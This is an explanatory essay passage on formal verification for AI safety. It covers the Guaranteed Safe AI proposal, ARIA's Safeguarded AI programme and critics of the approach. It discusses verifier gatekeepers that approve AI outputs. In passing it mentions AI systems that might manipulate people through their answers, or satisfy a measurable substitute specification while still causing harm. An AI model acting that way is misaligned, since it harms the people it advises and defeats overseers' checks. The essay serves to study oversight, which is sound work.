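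A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A series of ordinary requests might trigger such a bug, so the model of the world would have to include the code of every server the program could contact. The commenter considers it far more feasible to prove that the program itself behaves correctly on any input.

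An engineer can prove something about a program's own behaviour using a model in which the rest of the world may do anything, so the proof holds wherever the program runs. A proof about the program's effects on other systems needs a model of those systems and has to be checked again when they change.

Conversation is harder still, because whether advice does harm depends on what the listener believes, what they do next and who else is affected. There is no agreed list of states from which to build cells.

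### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend formal guarantees to much more capable AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

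The AI system can be a network that nobody understands because, as with a shield, its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. The same world model and specification can therefore be used for many AI systems, just as the corridor table is used for many controllers.

A simulation relation would connect the world model to a more detailed description of reality. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide, and one of the highest levels requires a formal proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. They note that sound abstraction is also known as reverse simulation. The corridor table meets the same requirement by listing every cell the robot can reach.

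Such relations can be stacked, so a traffic model might rest on a model of vehicle mechanics, which rests on physics. The laws of physics are extremely well tested, but they are still empirical claims. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from data.

When the model must include people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, as for the cart in the corridor. They also allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved in the model holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This resembles the earlier formula with δ. An engineer can calculate δ from two known systems, but ε depends on how wrong the model is about the world,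 and it cannot be determined for one environment using data from another.

### The research programme in 2026

The main programme built on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. It originally aimed to build support for "gatekeepers" that check what powerful AI systems do, by showing that AI can work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees.

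In late 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

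The current director, Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It plans to move on to the control of physical systems, such as power grids, as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

Other researchers hope to learn the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a formally analysable model as they explore, and cites evidence that the error of such models can be measured. An error averaged over the states visited so far, like the transition loss of Delgrange and colleagues, would not be enough to guarantee safety on a task that takes the agent to other states.

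### Cheap proofs and uncertain models

The American HACMS programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even in a manned helicopter, but the proofs took experts a great deal of work. That used to give critics a strong argument against formal verification, but AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of hard theorems. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

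This helps most where a proof requires ingenuity. It may help less with the braking car, where the time is spent computing bounds for thousands of cells. Even if proofs become easy to produce, a proof about the normal floor does not apply on ice. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

Dickson's objection concerns those assumptions. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they had no proof of a safe landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list possible threats and examine them directly.

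Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second proves less than they need. An AI system needs only one route that works to carry out a plan, and it can correct its course on the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route using a model that people can check.

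Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be imprecise and still support a proof. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Ammann applies this to machines that make DNA. Critics had argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it is conservative in the same way as rounding obstacles outwards. It also relies on the biological assumption that a sequence without such a protein can't do harm in another way.

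Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a more modest guarantee in the comments on Ammann's reply. A board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Because the proof concerns the machine's behaviour, it would hold no matter which customer or AI system sends the orders. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe for people.

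### Harms that resist specification

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system may satisfy the substitute and still do harm. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits of specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical.

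Sometimes engineers can avoid the hardest definitions by specifying what the whole system must achieve. The braking specification requires the car to stop in time, without defining what an obstacle looks like. This works because distance and speed are already part of the state, whereas a conversation has no such variables for harm.

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. For AI systems that might manipulate people through their answers, Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system could then give only that answer or none. This could work for some mathematical problems, but most requests for advice or an essay have many acceptable answers. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would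 remain.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite the dangers of AI in general when arguing that the approach is important, but describe well-understood, closed settings when arguing that it is feasible. Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The specification would concern the firewall's own behaviour, so a proof could hold whatever traffic arrived, including unforeseen attacks, but the project would not show how to specify harm in a conversation.
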